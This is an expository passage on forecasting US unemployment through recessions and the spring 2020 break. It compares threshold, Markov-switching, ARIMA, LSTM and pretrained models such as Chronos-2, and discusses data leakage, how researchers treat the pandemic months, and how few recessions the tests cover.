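Carriero and colleagues left January to June 2020 out of the scores for MACROCAST. Many researchers do the same, because the errors from a few months that spring can outweigh decades of ordinary errors. But advocates of neural networks expect the networks' largest gains in recessions, since unemployment behaves differently in a slump and a linear model has only one set of coefficients. Defenders of linear models reply that a network trained on a handful of recessions can't learn much about them, and that nothing in the data before 2020 resembled 2020.

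### Why unemployment rises fast and falls slowly

A firm can lay off a thousand people in a day but needs months to recruit as many, and people who have lost their jobs take time to find suitable new ones. The US unemployment rate rose by an average of 0.19 percentage points a month between May 2007 and October 2009, then fell by about 0.06 points a month until it was back to 4.4%.

Recessions are also short. By the official National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates that Chung lists, the six US recessions between 1980 and 2020 lasted 2 to 18 months, and the expansions between them lasted 12 to 128 months. About 88% of the months were in expansions.

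### Threshold and Markov-switching models

Econometricians have long had a nonlinear answer to this problem, which is to fit a separate linear equation for each phase of the cycle. In a threshold autoregression, which Howell Tong developed in the late 1970s, the equation changes when an observed quantity crosses a certain value. Alan Montgomery, Victor Zarnowitz, Ruey Tsay and George Tiao fitted one to quarterly US unemployment from 1948 to 1993 in *Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate* (1998):

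d(t) = 0.01 + 0.73 d(t−1) + 0.10 d(t−2) if d(t−2) is at most 0.1

d(t) = 0.18 + 0.80 d(t−1) − 0.56 d(t−2) otherwise

Here d(t) is the change in the rate from the previous quarter. The model forecasts a further rise of 0.23 points after two consecutive rises of 0.2 points, but a further fall of only 0.16 points after two consecutive falls of 0.2 points. It has six coefficients, plus the threshold and the choice of which past change to compare with the threshold.

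A Markov-switching model, which James Hamilton popularized in 1989, treats the phase as hidden. The economy moves between phases with fixed probabilities, and the model estimates from recent data how likely each phase is. In Montgomery and colleagues' version, the unemployment rate falls by an average of 0.10 percentage points a quarter in one phase and rises by 0.31 in the other. If the second phase has a 70% probability next quarter, the forecast, ignoring the effect of recent changes in unemployment, is a rise of 0.7 × 0.31 − 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.19 points.

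They tested both models against a linear ARIMA model, with forecasts starting in the fourth quarter of 1968. The table gives the ratio of the threshold model's RMSFE to the linear model's, calculated from their squared errors.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Forecasts made in contractions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
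| Forecasts made in expansions | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

Over the whole period, the threshold model was no better than the linear one. It was up to 15% better in contractions and up to 8% worse in expansions, and these differences cancelled out. The Markov-switching model's gains in contractions were smaller and less consistent.

The evidence on contractions is also limited. The ratios are consistent with each other only if about 13% of the forecasts started in a contraction. With roughly 100 quarters in the test, that is about thirteen forecasts, spread over five recessions.

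A forecaster could keep the gain and avoid the loss by using the threshold model only in contractions, but the start of a contraction is hard to recognize in time. Chung's table shows that the NBER announced the start of each of the last six recessions four to twelve months late. The 1990 and 2020 recessions were already over when it announced them.

An LSTM's gates can make the same kind of switch, but the network has to learn it from the same few contractions while estimating thousands of weights instead of six coefficients.

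### What a break does to each model

A break can be a lasting shift in the level of a series or a sharp movement that soon reverses. The break in spring 2020 was mostly the second kind, with US unemployment rising from 3.5% in February to 4.4% in March and 14.8% in April, then falling to 13.2% in May.

The table gives forecasts of those rates from four models. The ARIMA(1,1,0) has φ = 0.4, as in the earlier examples. The autoregression with a fixed mean assumes that 97% of any gap from a long-run average of 5.7% remains after a month. The LSTM is the one-unit cell, with hand-picked weights, used to explain how LSTMs work.

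| Forecast | Actual rate | Persistence | ARIMA | Fixed mean | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020, from February | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| April 2020, from March | 14.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| May 2020, from April | 13.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| April 2021, from April 2020 | 6.1 | 14.8 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 15.9 |

All four forecasts for April were too low by about ten percentage points, because the unemployment figures up to March gave no sign of such a large jump. The forecasts for later months differed.

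The ARIMA model works with changes, so it restarts from the new level, 14.8%, as persistence does. That is the right response to a lasting shift. But the model also extrapolates the jump and forecasts a further rise to 19.0% in May. Economists made the same mistake, with a consensus forecast close to 20%, even though they had more information. About 18 million of the 23 million people unemployed in April were on temporary layoff, and many of them could return to work as soon as businesses reopened.

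The model's fixed mean pulls every forecast back towards 5.7%. This made it the most accurate of the four a year ahead, although its forecast was still almost six points too high. If unemployment had stayed at 14.8%, only the ARIMA model would have done worse.

The same pull toward the mean hurt forecasts in 2021, when US inflation rose and stayed high. *BISTRO*, the Bank for International Settlements' paper on its model of that name, reports that standard benchmarks mechanically forecast a return to the mean, while its pretrained network correctly predicted that inflation would persist. The model was built on Moirai, a network released in 2024, so hindsight is hard to rule out.

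The LSTM's forecasts hardly differ from persistence. Its tanh function is almost at its maximum of 1 for a rise of 0.9 points, so a rise of 10.4 points has nearly the same effect. The cell cannot forecast a change of more than 0.09 points in a month. This limit kept it from overshooting in May as the ARIMA model did, but it would also keep it from forecasting a fast recovery. A real LSTM has many units and learned weights, but its units have the same upper and lower limits.

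Other networks use units that are zero below some point and rise in a straight line above it. Outside their training range, these networks extend the last line segment they learned. Before 2020, US unemployment had been above 10% in only ten months, all in 1982 and 1983. If a network was trained on the level of the rate, its forecasts from 14.8% therefore depend on a slope learned from very few observations.

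Some networks have a built-in rule for extrapolation. Godfrey and Gashler (2017), in *Neural Decomposition of Time-Series Data for Effective Generalization*, fitted a sum of sine waves plus a trend and let training adjust the length of each wave. They report more accurate forecasts than ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA on five datasets, including US unemployment. But sine waves repeat at regular intervals, while US expansions since 1980 have lasted from one year to more than ten, so a method like this can fit past cycles well and still put the next recession in the wrong year.

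More varied training data may already include something similar to a given break. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanovic, 2026) examines the failure to forecast the 2021 inflation. Survey respondents over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected higher inflation from early 2021, while younger people's expectations did not change. Across three exercises, the experience behind a forecast mattered more than the sophistication of the model.

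The best argument for using pretrained networks in a crisis is that their training data contain many collapses and rebounds from other fields. MACROCAST's simulated training series include a Markov-switching process, in which the average, the volatility and the speed of return to the average all depend on a hidden regime. TimesFM-3 performed reasonably well on simulated series with sudden jumps in level.

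### Results by period

*Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* reports that most of its industry models failed to generalise around 2020. In natural resources, the network forecast too little growth during sudden surges in employment. In sectors such as transport and utilities, it often forecast sharp reversals one to two months late. The paper attributes the errors to the network's limited ability to extrapolate beyond historical precedent.

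A delay of one to two months is long for a network that forecasts only seven days ahead, since a persistence forecast over that horizon lags turning points by only one week. It is also surprising because the study's weekly figures, interpolated from monthly ones, already contained information about the next month. The paper concludes that LSTNet's skip connections and linear part, which were meant to help it follow such changes, were not enough, and suggests adding leading indicators or attention.

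Chan-Lau and Quach's LSTM beat a VAR on unemployment after 2020, but only because the VAR did so badly.

Carriero and colleagues plotted MACROCAST's error relative to the AR(1)'s over each twelve-month stretch from 1999 to 2024. For every series they examined closely, the more accurate model changed repeatedly. MACROCAST's advantage was largest around the 2001 recession and especially in 2008 and 2009, for payrolls, unemployment and the federal funds rate. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019.

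They see this as consistent with a network that captures nonlinear behaviour in turbulent periods. The weakness of the AR(1) could also explain it, since a linear model with more lags or more series might have improved on the AR(1) in the same recessions. They did not plot the Bayesian VAR in the same way. The network also did poorly when interest rates climbed steadily in 2022 and 2023, a large change in the economy but an easy one to extrapolate.

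*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* found that pretrained models matched or beat classical ones at forecasting GDP in stable conditions but lost accuracy during rapid shocks. *LGB+* compared linear models, tree-based methods, feedforward networks and a pretrained transformer on six US series, one, two and four quarters ahead. Most models that did well before the pandemic, whether linear or nonlinear, struggled after it, and vice versa.

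### Chronos-2's lead in crises

The most direct evidence that a neural network forecasts better in crises comes from *Macroeconomics with Foundation Models* (Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, 2026), which compares Chronos-2 with a Bayesian VAR on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. According to Carriero and colleagues' account of the paper, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises, when structural breaks made linear models unreliable.

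Training Chronos-2 further on a short macroeconomic sample made its forecasts worse for most series and horizons. Guerron-Quintana and colleagues think the network fitted that sample too closely and lost some of the more general patterns it had learned in pretraining. This is consistent with the argument that one country's history contains too few crises to learn from.

One of the three researchers who made the comparison has ties to Amazon, which developed Chronos-2. Guerron, who wrote *Chronos-2* (2026), a set of slides about the model, is an economist at Boston College and an Amazon Scholar.

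Leakage could produce the same pattern of results. Suppose a network has memorized past unemployment rates to within half a point. In an ordinary month, a persistence forecast misses by less than 0.2 points, so the memorized rates don't help. But unemployment rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 7.3% a year later. A year-ahead persistence forecast made that December would have missed by 2.3 points, and the memorized rates would cut the error to half a point or less. Gains that appear mostly in crises could therefore come from either memorization or real skill.

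Chronos-2 could have acquired such a memory in training. *Chronos-2* (2025) came out in October 2025, more than five years after the last US recession, so any test on a past US recession uses data that already existed when the model was trained.

Leakage is possible even though economic data are a small part of what these models train on. Slides by the BIS (2026) put economics and finance at 0.1% of the training data for Moirai, a comparable model. Moirai trained on about 27 billion observations, so that share is about 27 million, some 270 times the roughly 100,000 observations in all of FRED-MD.

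The housing forecasts give the strongest reason to suspect leakage. In the real-time test by Carriero and colleagues, Chronos-2's error for the typical housing series was 12% below the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 24% below it twelve months ahead. MACROCAST, which is free of leakage, reduced the error by only 4% and 8%. Forecasts normally lose their advantage at longer horizons, but Chronos-2's grew, and the housing slump of 2007 to 2009 is one of the most recognisable movements in the database. However, Chronos-2 is also 120 times larger than MACROCAST and may simply be better at following slow cycles. Carriero and colleagues say that its advantage could partly reflect its broader training data.

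Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the labour market, because MACROCAST also gained most in recessions. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the same real-time test, which includes the 2008 recession but not early 2020, Chronos-2's error one month ahead was within 1% of the Bayesian VAR's for both payrolls and unemployment. A large lead for Chronos-2 in 2008 would therefore have to be offset by losses in calm months. At twelve months, Chronos-2 was 8% ahead on payrolls and 5% ahead on unemployment, but the Bayesian VAR was less accurate than the AR(1) at that horizon.

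A crisis test with less risk of leakage suggests the opposite. In a student thesis, Kourntidis forecast Microsoft's share price in three periods of market disruption. Persistence and ARIMA did best in the 2022 downturn, the period least exposed to leakage. Share prices are close to a random walk, so this is weak evidence about unemployment. A proper answer requires a recession that starts after a model's release. The clean test on 2025 and 2026, in which AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, included no recession.

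### How researchers handle the pandemic months

Researchers have to decide how to treat data from spring 2020 both when they estimate the models and when they score them. Either decision can change which model ranks first.

Including the pandemic months in the score can reverse the ranking of the ARIMA(1,1,0) and persistence. Suppose a test covers 238 ordinary months, with a typical surprise of 0.15 percentage points, plus April and May 2020. The ARIMA model's RMSE is 8% below that of persistence on the ordinary months but 9% above it over all 240. The reversal comes from a single forecast, the ARIMA model's 19.0% for May 2020. April 2020 alone accounts for more than 90% of persistence's total squared error.

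The first score is the better guide to ordinary months, and the second describes what a forecaster would have experienced. Publishing both shows readers how much the results depend on two months.

The simplest way to estimate the model is to keep all the data. The reversal in May 2020 then dominates the least-squares estimate, as it does for payrolls. Adding the changes from March to December 2020 to 800 ordinary months would lower φ for unemployment from 0.4 to about 0.07. The model would then be only about 3% more accurate than persistence in later months, instead of 8%. Squared-error training also pushes a network to fit those few months.

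The second choice is to drop the months, which keeps φ at 0.4. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022) that dropping the extreme observations can be acceptable for estimating coefficients, but that the resulting forecasts greatly understate uncertainty.

Their own solution keeps the months and treats them as a burst of volatility. The model's surprise becomes s(t) × e(t), where s(t) is 1 until February 2020, takes a separately estimated value in each of March, April and May 2020, and then declines gradually. Estimation in effect divides each month's equation by s(t). In the example, April's error of 10 points is about 67 times the typical surprise, and a month with an s of 67 counts for about 1/4,500 as much as an ordinary one. The coefficients therefore barely move, and the forecast ranges are wide while s(t) is high.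 Joshi's University of Washington dissertation provides a Python package for estimating large Bayesian VARs that allow for the pandemic's volatility.

A related approach, by Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens, lets volatility change every period and adds occasional one-month outliers. The researcher doesn't have to specify the date of the break in advance, so the approach could also handle future breaks.

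The fourth choice is clipping, which MACROCAST's training uses. Carriero and colleagues cap any value in the historical part of the training data that is more than 25 median absolute deviations from the median. For monthly changes in the unemployment rate, this limit is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the network would train on April 2020 as a rise of about 2.5 points instead of 10.4.

These choices affect comparisons between networks and linear models because researchers often treat the two differently. Bounded units or capped training data give a network some protection against the extreme values of 2020, while an ordinary VAR or AR(1) has none, so a network's lead since 2020 may come partly from handling outliers. A fair comparison would use a Bayesian VAR with one of these adjustments, but the Bayesian VAR in the MACROCAST test assumes constant volatility.

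### Too few recessions to tell

The table counts the US recessions in the test periods of some of the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Test period | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and colleagues | 1968–1993 | 5 |
| Stock and Watson | 1973–1996 | 4 |
| Cook and Smalter Hall | 1997–2015 | 2 |
| Carriero and colleagues, MACROCAST | 1999–2024, without early 2020 | 2 |
| Lopes Muniz | 2000–2019 | 2 |
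| Chung | 2006–2021 | 2 |
| Ebrahim and colleagues, FRED-MD | 2025–2026 | 0 |

The oldest tests cover the most recessions, but none of them includes an LSTM or a pretrained model. Chung's is the only modern test built to predict recessions themselves. It used 194 monthly vintages, and the LSTM and GRU beat linear models at all five horizons. But only 20 of the 180 months in its test period are recession months, and 18 of those belong to one recession.

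The 26 recession months in the MACROCAST test are much closer to two independent observations than to 26, because all the forecasts made during one recession tend to miss in the same direction. If the months were independent and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, an improvement of about 18% in RMSE would be significant.

Suppose each recession counts as one test of two forecasting models. If the models are equally good, a given one has a one-in-four chance of beating the other in two recessions out of two. It would have to win five in a row for that chance to fall below 5%. The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, or one every six years on average, so a test that started today would need about thirty years.
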